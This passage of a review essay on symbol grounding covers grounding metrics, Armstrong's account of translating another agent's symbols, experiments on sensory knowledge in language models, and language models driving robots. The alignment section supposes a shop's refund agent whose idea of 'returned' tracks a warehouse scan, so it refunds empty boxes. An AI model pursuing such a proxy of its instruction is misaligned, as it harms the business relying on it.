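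Taddeo and Floridi partly answered this by saying that the environment sets the rewards and no programmer supervises the robots. In a simulation, though, somebody has to decide which behaviour earns energy. Nobody decides this in nature, but then the condition has to allow meaning to come from selection by consequences. Harnad's learner, who finds out which mushrooms are edible by eating them, would then meet the condition too. So the action-based proposal fails the condition on a strict reading, and on a looser reading it passes along with some of its rivals. The looser reading is still useful because it distinguishes learning from consequences from being taught by someone who already knows the answer.

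### Measuring one word in one agent

The condition is either met or not, whereas Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, prefer a set of measurements. They distinguish grounding from general ability, since a very capable model can be ungrounded for some tasks and a model that can do little can be well grounded within its small domain. Measuring grounding requires first fixing the context, the type of meaning (reference to things, inference or social norms), the disturbances that a word should survive, and the range of cases to judge by.

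Their worked example is a small neural network in a simulated world, a 10-by-10 square. It receives a command and outputs the coordinates it will travel to. RED stands for a landmark at (8, 8) and NORTH for one unit up, so RED NORTH means (8, 9). The network trained for 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for ending close to the target. A journey succeeds if it ends less than 0.5 units from the target.

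| Criterion | What it requires | Result for RED |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The system's own mechanisms link word to meaning. In the strong form, it also acquired them by learning or evolution. | Strong form met |
| Preservation | A single word keeps its intended meaning. | The agent goes to (7.941, 8.224), an error of 0.23 |
| Correlational faithfulness | Whole expressions have their intended meanings. | RED NORTH gives (7.726, 9.522), an error of 0.59 and so a failure |
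| Etiological faithfulness | A mechanism exists because it helped the system succeed, and switching it off lowers the success rate. | Switching off the part that handles the second word lowers the rate by zero |
| Robustness | Small disturbances change the meaning only a little. | Noise of size 0.5 inside the network moves the destination by 0.18 |
| Compositionality | The meaning of a phrase follows from its parts, even in new combinations. | RED NORTH lands 0.22 from the sum of the agent's own RED and NORTH. RED WEST, a combination kept out of training, fails |

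Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that the zero for etiological faithfulness is misleading. The agent misses the target with or without the part being tested, so removing the part can't lower the success rate. The part does help the agent get closer to the target. Without it, the agent ignores NORTH and ends 0.78 units away instead of 0.59. But this part handles direction words, so the test provides little evidence about what makes RED work.

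The agent failed on RED NORTH because it combined the two words badly, though its RED and NORTH were each good enough for the task. By Quigley and Maynard's own numbers, adding the agent's RED to its NORTH gives (7.844, 9.338), which is 0.37 from the target and would have counted as a success. They instead attribute the failure to the agent's imprecise RED, and write that even perfect addition would have taken it to the wrong place.

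The mark for authenticity also looks generous. The network has no camera and receives only words. If someone moved the landmark to the opposite corner, RED would still send the agent to (8, 8), so it's hard to say that RED refers to the landmark rather than a spot on the floor. The designers chose that spot and wrote the reward that enforced it. Taddeo and Floridi would object to both, but the authenticity criterion is met once the learning happens inside the agent.

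Quigley and Maynard predict that a language model trained only on text will have a profile they call "fluent empty". It combines words well and handles paraphrases, but training did not select its internal states for success at tasks in the world. They think preference tuning leaves the link to truth indirect, so they require more for grounding than Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that tuning for factual accuracy can be enough.

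### The encyclopaedia in Linear A

This kind of measurement needs a list of correct meanings, which the designers of the 10-by-10 world had because they built that world. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, considers how one agent can work out what another's symbols mean without such a list.

He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody has deciphered, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia alone is nearly useless, although it contains exactly as much information, in the statistical sense, as it did when people could read it. With the short text, a reader can translate the encyclopaedia and learn an enormous amount.

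Armstrong explains this with maps between features. Let *F_W* be the features of the world, *F_A* the author's symbols and *F_B* the reader's. The author's grounding is a map *g_A* from *F_W* to *F_A*, and the reader's is a map *g_B* from *F_W* to *F_B*. The bilingual text supplies

*g_B* ∘ *g_A*⁻¹ : *F_A* → *F_B*,

which goes back from the author's symbol to the thing and then forward to the reader's symbol for it. The text can be short because it only has to match symbols, and the encyclopaedia supplies the facts. Suppose instead that a random process had produced a book of the same length. A key that turned this book into a true account of the world would have to contain all the facts itself.

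The bilingual text helps only a reader whose own symbols are already grounded, so it can't help Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary. But Armstrong adds that patterns within a text are evidence of what its words refer to. Suppose "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" probably means fur. If "snark" nearly always appears with "gavagai", then "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. The inference works because the writer's way of describing rabbits developed through dealing with real ones.

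Armstrong then drops the world's features from the account, since nobody can cleanly define something like "human being" in terms of physics, and compares the two agents' features directly. A feature of A's is perfectly grounded for B if, whatever B has observed, B's estimate of that feature equals B's estimate of one of its own features. This condition is usually too strict. If the feature is the number of people in a room, for example, B should trust A's count when only A is in the room, but not when only B is. Armstrong therefore replaces the question of whether A's symbols are grounded with "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?"

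### Aims stated in words

Contexts matter because an interpretation can give correct predictions for years and still be wrong about what is inside the other agent. In another of Armstrong's examples, A feels fear and disgust together only when cold. B treats the combination as a single feature, "cold", and uses it to predict the temperature correctly, even though A has no such feature. B's prediction would be wrong the first time something else caused both feelings, such as A finding a rat in a warm kitchen.

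AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, meets the same difficulty wherever people state those aims in words. Suppose a shop tells its agent to refund customers who have returned their purchases. In every case the agent has learned from, the goods were back in the warehouse and the warehouse had scanned the parcel. The agent's internal state for "returned" might track the goods or the scan, and no test on ordinary orders could show which. When people begin posting empty boxes, the warehouse scans parcels with no goods in them. An agent whose state tracks the scan will refund these customers, and will be following its instruction according to what it means by "returned". Armstrong says that features "splinter" when a category that used to work well enough has to be divided, as when someone learns that dogs and wolves require different treatment.

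Skill in an open world makes this problem more serious. A planner that meets an unlisted object often gets stuck, and somebody notices. An agent that can improvise will work around the object and keep pursuing whatever "returned" now refers to. Stable reference wouldn't be enough for alignment, because training could have pushed an agent towards some other aim even if it tracked returned goods perfectly.

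### Did the problem go away?

Language models learned to write, program and answer questions from text, without first learning about physical objects as children do. Many people had expected that a machine would need that first stage before it could use language well. One conclusion is that grounding was never necessary for most tasks. Müller sums up AI researchers' attitude to philosophers as "We couldn't care less and we are doing just fine." He himself thinks the only urgent problem is to reproduce the abilities that meaning gives people, and that the experience of understanding is a separate, much harder problem.

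In 2020, Armstrong predicted that OpenAI's GPT models would level off at or near the best human ability because they lacked grounding. He reasoned that a simplified model of how people write is enough to imitate them, so training would put no pressure on the GPT models to model the underlying physics. AI models have since passed that level in some fields. This may mean that grounding wasn't needed in those fields, or that later training added the pressure he thought would be missing. He had named reinforcement learning as one possible source.

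According to the opposing view, the grounding problem persists as errors of generalization. Training moves the boundary of a category such as "returned" to wherever it gives the right results on the training cases. That boundary may match the real one in those cases but differ elsewhere, and it may drift once training no longer constrains it. Quigley and Maynard call a system that gets right answers through such shortcuts "lucky", and they expect it to fail when conditions change.

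The two views agree about most of what models do well but disagree about the remaining errors. On the first view, these should shrink as models improve, and on the second they will recur until something keeps tying the categories to the world. The errors alone can't settle this, because people with well-grounded words also generalize badly. How a learner responds to a mistake is more informative. A small child may call every four-legged animal a dog, but then meets some cows, hears the right word and changes the category for good. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning* (2025) lists the equivalent steps for a machine: reject what doesn't fit, group it into a new category, and learn that category without forgetting the old ones. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training can use a correction while it remains in the text being processed. For the correction to last,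 someone has to store it where the model will read it again, or train the model further.

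## Experiments on what models learn about things from text and images

The disputes about reference depend partly on what training puts into a model's internal states, which researchers can investigate directly in three main ways. They can measure the correlation between human judgements and a model's answers or vectors, where 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation. They can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from the model's internal state. They can also intervene by altering the internal state and checking whether the output changes.

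*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) recounts earlier findings that text-only models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours, and can generalise spatial terms like "left" and "right". Newer studies measure which features of things text leaves out and test whether images supply them.

### Rating a flower by smell

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 English words on scales that people had already used. Some scales cover general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others measure how much people experience it through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body), or by acting with each of five parts of the body. A model would answer that it had no body if asked how much it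 experienced things by sensing or moving, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The test therefore measures what a model can report about people's experience.

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models did very well on some general qualities. For example, when rating how good or bad things are, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.93 with the human average. Because individual people disagree, Xu, Peng and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with a person about as well as people agree with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no shortfall.

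| Kind of scale | All four models together | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 accounts for every success on the senses and movement. Gemini had none there, despite its training on images.

The evidence that images helped is that the newer models tended to improve more on scales more closely related to vision. The researchers measured how strongly human ratings on each scale correlated with human ratings for vision. The correlation is strong for how easily people can picture something and close to zero for taste. It explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

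That pattern is what one would expect if images had helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and the companies haven't published the details of the training. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so images can't be the only way to reach that level. Nor do they guarantee it. GPT-4o mini accepts images, yet its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's when Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested it for *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*

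Wu, Conde and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of 2,358 words. They compared the model's arrangement of words with people's, where words with similar sensory and motor ratings sit close together. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words, but training on a question-and-answer version of the task helped much less. Training on human ratings was enough to make the model's sensory ratings far more like people's, without any sensory input.

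The original human ratings are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. To avoid this, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple statistics on older, fixed word vectors instead of a large language model. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compared sensory ratings predicted from word vectors with people's choices about invented words. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for vision, but only 0.18 for smell, which could be due to chance. Invented words don't refer to anything, so agreement with people about a word's sensory feel doesn't by itself show that the word has a referent.

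Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, but they tested something else. They had LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta, supply the word for descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". After 24 examples it was right 89% of the time. They then used the vectors it had formed from the descriptions to predict which things people consider similar. Those predictions correlated at 0.776 with human ratings, compared with 0.464 for a set of older word vectors. In another test, the vectors matched people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

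So a model learns a lot from text about how things compare, and less about how each one looks, smells or feels. Knowledge of comparisons is what we would expect from relational grounding. A reader who has never tasted citrus fruit can still learn that a lemon is more similar to a lime than to a brick.

### Free association

Rating scales specify which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared ratings with a task that doesn't specify a feature. They asked 21 models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. Human coders who re-sorted some of the answers got nearly the same results.

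For each noun, the researchers compared the mix of categories in each model's answers with the mix in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two separate groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. In both experiments, the models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

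When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. On this task, larger models did better. The contrast suggests that the models contain much of the information but, unlike people, use it only when asked for it.

The researchers looked for that information inside two of Google's Gemma models, using a second network that separates a model's internal state into many features. On most dimensions, the activity of the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. They then set individual features in one of the models to a high value and repeated the association task. Raising a social feature increased the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points, and raising a sensory one increased the share of sensory and motor answers by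 5.3 points. These features therefore affect what the model writes, though some also respond to words outside their category.

Some of the gap in free association may arise because developers train chatbots to give informative answers. A chatbot asked what "justice" brings to mind may offer something like a definition, where a person would recall feeling cheated. The people in the first experiment also responded to German nouns, while the models received English translations. I would be surprised if either difference explained a gap this large, but they make the two numbers less directly comparable. Even a model that listed only verbal associations for "justice" could still be talking about justice, as a lawyer who did the same would be.

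The wording of a prompt can also bring out visual information. Wang, Isola and Cheung gave text-only models captions of pictures and measured how closely the models' groupings of the captions matched a vision model's groupings of the pictures. If each model lists the ten items it treats as most similar to a given one, and the two lists share four items, the score is 0.4. When the researchers told a language model to imagine seeing the scene and let it write for a while, its groupings moved closer to the vision model's. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene moved them closer to an audio model's.

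Sensory words helped only when they suited the scene. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues added random visual words to the captions, and when they replaced the sensory words in the model's own descriptions with neutral ones. The visual instruction had a small practical benefit, raising a model's score from 64.8% to 67.1% when it answered questions about pictures from captions alone.

### One word in the scene and another in speech

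None of these comparisons shows how a model connects a thing in its surroundings to the word for it. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to watch this connection form. The training text came from transcripts of conversations with children, in which transcribers noted what was happening as well as what people said. For example, a transcriber might note that a child takes a book from her mother, and the next line might be the mother talking about the book.

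The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, an environmental one for the notes and a linguistic one for speech. Ordinarily, both uses of "book" would be the same token. Here, the network had to learn from the transcripts that book_ENV and book_LAN were related.

To test the network, they wrote a scene in which a child asks for a new book, followed by the unfinished remark "I love this". They measured the probability of book_LAN as the next token, then replaced book_ENV in the scene with the token for some other thing, such as a toy, and measured again. What they call grounding information gain is the average of

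log [ P(book_LAN | scene with book_ENV) / P(book_LAN | scene with toy_ENV) ].

If the probability were 4% with the book in the scene and 1% with the toy, the ratio would be 4 and its natural logarithm about 1.39. A gain of zero would mean the scene made no difference. The researchers averaged over 100 nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It stayed close to zero in the LSTM, an older design. Early in training, the gain was largest for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other. That relation later weakened while the gain kept growing, so the networks had learned more than which tokens tend to appear together.

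Wu, Ma and colleagues then looked for the parts of the transformer responsible. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some heads in the middle layers, which they call aggregate heads, carried information from the environmental token to the position where the network had to predict the spoken word. The researchers disabled these heads by setting their output to zero and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word. Late in training, surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so the typical probability of the right word roughly halved. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76. Other heads, which collect information at the environmental token itself, mattered little.

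This is good evidence that the network uses those heads to predict the word. It is less clear that this counts as "symbol grounding", because the environmental tokens are themselves words that a transcriber wrote. In this experiment the network learned to match one vocabulary with another, much as a reader of Armstrong's bilingual text matches Linear A with English. The paper acknowledges that one can naturally view this part of the work as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect to each other.

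A second version of the experiment used photographs in place of the notes. A vision model trained without text turned each photograph into vectors, and for the mismatched condition an image generator painted over the object. Disabling the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.11. The network here connects words with photographs and not just with other words, but it never had to do anything with an actual book.

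### What pictures add

The fairest test of what images contribute compares a text-only model with a version of the same model trained further on pictures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, as part of a test of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sensation or a movement. One asks whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with hands behind the back.

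In four matched pairs of models, the versions trained on images scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average. Yang and colleagues call this no clear advantage. The version trained on images scored higher in every pair, so images may have helped a little, but the paired versions also differed in other parts of their training. The best model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

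On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6% and people 88%. On visual questions it scored 60% and people 85%. The models did worst on the one sense for which some of them had training data, which is odd if their problem is a lack of sense organs. Many of the visual questions require mentally turning, folding or cutting a shape, while a typical question about taste asks which of four foods is least likely to be bitter. Text contains many remarks about bitter foods and very few about which way the bottom half of a 3 faces. The models of 2024 were probably held back more by a lack of practice at spatial reasoning than by a lack of sight. Further training on some of the questions raised GPT-4o mini from 58% to 79%, but spatial questions were still its weakest.

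Images might matter more to a model that has read little. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) trained small models on about ten million words, roughly what a child hears. Word vectors normally start as random numbers, but Bylinina computed the starting vectors for many words from pictures of the things they name, then trained the models on text alone. The title refers to St Augustine, who wrote that he learned to speak by watching his elders point at things and name them.

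On most standard tests, which cover grammar, the pictures made no consistent difference. On a test of what properties objects have, accuracy rose in all nine versions of the model, by 1.30 points on average. Bylinina then built a test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where the model should assign the first a higher probability. Models that started with visual vectors scored two to three points higher, and this held in three repetitions with different random starts.

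Words with pictures are mostly common words, so, as Bylinina shows, the data don't establish that the pictures taught the models about the things pictured. After she adjusted for word frequency, pairs of words with pictures gained 0.012 and the other pairs gained 0.010, which is hardly a difference. She tried to separate the effect of pictures from that of frequency by generating pictures for 1,155 rarer words. These words didn't improve, but several of them shared each generated picture, so their starting vectors were nearly identical and could not have taught the model much about any one word.

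The visual start had a lasting effect, again on the relations between words. By the end of training, the vectors pointed in almost entirely new directions, but the pattern of similarities among them still correlated at 0.31 with the pattern in the pictures, compared with 0.10 for the same words in a model without a visual start.

### Removing a direction

A model might also use what it learned from images while it works on text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this by removing something from the model's internal state. They averaged a model's vectors for text, averaged its vectors for images, and took the difference between the averages as a direction *v* of length 1. While the model read a text-only question, they changed each internal vector *h* to

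*h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*.

The term *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Setting α = 1 removes the component of *h* along *v* and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged.

In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on text and images together, accuracy at following written instructions for moving around a grid fell by 27.6 points. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the change hadn't simply damaged the model. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. The method harmed spatial tasks more than logical ones in nine of ten models, and in the tenth after the researchers recalculated the direction from real images. The harm wasn't always limited to spatial tasks. In a model called BAGEL, the same kind of change also lowered the score on a test of school mathematics by 53.6 points.

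Zhang and colleagues argue that training on images introduced the direction in Chameleon, because removing it from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design, lowered its navigation score by only 2 points. I find this comparison weak. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, and two networks that start from different random numbers will generally use different directions for the same thing. A direction taken from Chameleon may therefore mean nothing in LLaMA, even if LLaMA represents the same thing along another direction.

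The Qwen models allow a better comparison because Alibaba made the image version by training the text version further. Removing the image version's direction from Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained on images, lowered spatial accuracy by 18.5 points relative to logical accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in Qwen, training on images strengthened a structure that training on text had already produced.

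This helps explain a result that at first seems to contradict theirs. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in shuffled order, and asked how many of each shape the picture would contain. Qwen2.5 and Mistral models trained on images did well when given the picture, but when given only the code, they did about as badly as their text-only counterparts.

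Singh and colleagues also trained probes to read the number of each shape from the models' internal states. The probes did better than chance and better than probes trained on a network with random parameters, so the models had computed something relevant to the shapes. But the probes did no better on the models trained on images than on the text-only ones.

The two studies measure different things. Removing a direction shows that a model depends on it for a task, but the model may have been just as good at the task before training on images, perhaps by using an earlier form of the same structure. Singh and colleagues measured whether training on images improved the models, and on their task it didn't. They could, however, improve a model by training a copy of it to produce, from the code alone, the internal states that the original had when it received the picture. The copy then counted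 shapes from code more accurately, even for pictures more complex than those in its training, although it hadn't been trained to count. Ordinary training on pictures and questions had put little pressure on the model to form those states from text.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case where a probe and an intervention gave conflicting results. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, a probe using a single direction was right 73% of the time, yet removing that direction didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning. The information was present, but the model didn't depend on that direction for it. Armstrong's observer makes a similar mistake when he reads "cold" from a combination of fear and disgust.

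### The jacket or the scan?

A correlation shows that two things vary together, a probe shows that information can be recovered from the model, and an intervention shows that the output depends on the part altered. None of them establishes what a state in the model refers to. The shop agent's state for "returned" might track either the jacket or the warehouse's scan. On ordinary orders, where the two agree, the state would correlate with returned jackets, a probe could read it, and erasing it would stop the refunds, whichever of the two it tracked.

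Even an empty box wouldn't settle what the state represents. If the state is active because the database shows a scan, it could be correctly representing the scan or wrongly indicating that a jacket is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the answer depends on what training selected the state to do, which nobody can determine from the state as it is now.

The study of aggregate heads comes closest to addressing this, since Wu, Ma and colleagues followed the heads through training and measured surprisal, the quantity that training was reducing. The heads lowered surprisal, which is plausibly why training kept them. But they did so by helping to predict the next word of a transcript, and surprisal would have fallen just as much if the transcriber had invented the book. To give a state the function of representing jackets correctly, training would probably have to include cases where the text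 and the jacket disagreed, and score the model against the jacket.

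## Experiments that connect language models to robots

Connecting a language model to a robot makes it possible to test the model's words against physical objects, which training on text and pictures does not. If a warehouse database lists a jacket that is not on the shelf, a robot that reaches for it will close its gripper on air. Researchers have connected language models to robots in several ways, and much of their recent work examines whether the robot's movements depend on the words at all.

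### Robots that learned a few words

In 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look at a room again doesn't need an internal description of it, which could go out of date. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected drinks cans from people's offices. The part of Herbert that located a can steered the robot until the can was in front of it. The arm began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without receiving any message about the can. Because Herbert had no symbol for a can, Brooks mostly avoided Harnad's symbol grounding problem rather than solving it, and nobody could ask Herbert for a particular can.

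The computer scientist Luc Steels had robots invent their own words. In his naming games, two robots look at the same coloured samples. One picks a sample, finds a colour category that separates it from the others, and produces an invented word for that category. The other points to the sample it associates with the word. If it points to the wrong one, the first robot points to the right one, and both adjust their categories and vocabularies. After many games, a group of robots shares a set of colour words. In 2008, Steels declared, based on such experiments, that the symbol grounding problem had been solved.

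The experiment arguably breaks Taddeo and Floridi's ban on outside meanings, because the experimenters wrote the rules of the game and decided that pointing to the same sample counted as success. Nothing else the robots did depended on telling red from green. If the ban is relaxed to allow learning from consequences, the robots did ground their colour words, though the vocabulary was very small. Other early systems were just as narrow. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes SHRDLU, a 1972 program that obeyed commands like "put the red block on the green cube", but only in a simulated world of blocks. Language models, by contrast, came with a huge vocabulary but no robot.

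### Choosing from a menu

The simplest way to connect the two is to give the robot a fixed menu of skills and have the language model help to choose among them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that act on the physical world, describe how SayCan did this in 2022. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and the robot carries out the skill with the highest value of

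p(description | instruction) × p(success | current state).

The language model supplies the first number, which measures how well the description continues the text of the instruction. A separate network, the value function, supplies the second by estimating whether the skill would work from where the robot is now. Suppose someone asks for help with spilled coffee while no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

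| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the sink | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The robot looks for a sponge, whereas the language model alone would have had it try to grasp one that wasn't there. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80. This raises the product for that skill to 0.40, so the robot picks up the sponge.

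Only the value function depends on the robot's surroundings, and its only link to the language model's score is the skill's description. The list of skills also limits what people can ask for, because a robot with these three skills can't wipe twice or move a little to the left.

### Writing a program

Code as Policies, from 2023, had a language model write a short Python program for each instruction instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. The program calls perception functions that locate objects and control functions that move the arm, and it can do arithmetic and repeat steps. To put a moka pot on a stove, a program might outline the pot in the camera image, estimate its position, grip the handle, lift the pot, move it above the burner, lower it and let go. If the instruction changes to "the left burner", changing one line may be enough. In the paper's tests on long tasks with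 unfamiliar instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language.

In such a program, the perception function links the words "moka pot" to the actual pot, typically by using a separate vision network. The language model can write the whole program without receiving an image. If the vision network outlines a kettle instead, the program will put the kettle on the stove even though its code contains no errors.

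A program also depends on which functions it can call. When Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model wrote code for a real two-armed robot to fold a dress in 2025, the robot failed every time. But some failures that looked like limits of programs came from the models that wrote them. ASPIRE, a system in which a coding agent revises its programs after they fail, fitted a nut onto a peg in simulation 9% of the time when it used Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the same robot functions, it succeeded every time.

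Speed is harder to fix. CaP-X, a program-writing system, took a median of 845 seconds per attempt at a simulated task. OpenRUA, which gives a coding agent a terminal and access to the robot's sensors and motors, pauses the simulator while the agent reasons, but a real pot that has started to slip would keep slipping.

### From pixels to movement

A vision-language-action model needs no program in between. It receives camera images and an instruction and directly produces the next short stretch of movement, many times during a task. π0.5, a widely used example from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters with a smaller network, the action expert, of 300 million. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain how the action expert learns from demonstrations. Training takes the recorded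 movement *x*₁, a list of numbers, and a list of random numbers *x*₀, and mixes them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The action expert receives the mixture and learns to output *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the random numbers to the movement. For example, if one joint's random value is 0.2 and the demonstrated value is 0.8, the mixture at *t* = 0.5 is 0.5 and the correct output is 0.6. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from new random numbers and changes them in small steps, following its predicted directions, until they form a movement.

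An instruction helps a model predict a demonstrator's movements only if the images leave some doubt about what the demonstrator did, and often they leave very little. In an experiment in *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions completed 44.6% of its attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so a model could usually predict the next movement from the picture.

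### Salad dressing and alphabet soup

LIBERO, the most widely used test of these models, has the same weakness. Its simulated test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly, and the best models succeed on well over 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to find out what the models had learned.

In one task, Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the bottle of dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot grasped at the air where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still went for the dressing with nearly the same movement. A model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when given both tasks in one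 instruction.

Unlike Quigley and Maynard's small network, these robots had cameras, but they still reached for an object's old position after it had moved. In the simulator, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) dropped to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. For π0.5, this happened at about 0.4 units.

LIBERO-PRO turns these observations into a benchmark by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. A related test, LIBERO-Plus, also varies the camera angle, lighting, sensor noise and the robot's starting position, according to *AgenticRoboRL* (2026). In the published LIBERO-PRO results, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero whenever the positions or the task changed, and π0.5 scored at most 1% when the task changed.

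Part of that collapse came from a mistake in the scoring. In *RoboDuo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that LIBERO-PRO's official procedure takes the instruction from the name of the task's file, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot therefore receives the old instruction but the software scores it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would fail. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with matching instructions, using a version of π0.5 that they had also evaluated on standard LIBERO. The table gives success rates in per cent for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

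| Task group | Standard LIBERO | Positions changed: published | Positions changed: repeated | Task changed: published | Task changed: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.4 | 20 | 63.6 | 1 | 60.6 |
| Object | 98.0 | 17 | 20.0 | 1 | 25.2 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 38 | 39.0 | 0 | 24.2 |
| Long | 93.6 | 8 | 12.6 | 1 | 11.2 |

In three of the four groups, the scores for changed positions stayed almost the same. The higher scores for changed tasks in those groups probably come mostly from the corrected instructions rather than from a better version of the model. So π0.5 sometimes responds to its instructions, but its average over the eight changed conditions is only 32%, compared with 97% on the standard test.

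Average success rates also obscure large differences between tasks. *RHO* (2026) reports that after the objects had changed places, π0.5 picked up the barbecue sauce in every trial and the butter in about half, but almost never succeeded with the other objects. A robot that could generally find the object named would not fail so selectively.

Systems in which a general language model handles the instruction do much better. Li and colleagues report that OpenRUA scored 87.0% over the same eight conditions. Harness VLA scored 92.6% when GPT-6 Astra planned the steps and called a vision-language-action model to carry out some of them. That vision-language-action model scored 50.0% by itself. A language model can evidently keep track of which object the instruction names when the scene changes, and networks that learned words and movements together from demonstrations do this less reliably.

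### Which words move the arm

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the influence of individual words inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia. They showed each model a moment from a recorded demonstration but changed the instruction. They then estimated how much the error in the predicted movement would change if one layer of the network behaved as it had under the original instruction. A large change means the layer carries information from the words to the movement.

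Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest effects on the robot's movement. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had a much smaller effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as little as using a synonym. A likely explanation is that a word like "left" distinguishes between two movements that are both possible in the same scene, whereas the robot can usually tell from the image which object to pick up. The result is more certain for GR00T because most of the estimates came from a fast approximation, which closely matched exact measurements in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09). Even in GR00T, a large effect shows only that the word changes the movement, and the robot could still move the wrong way.

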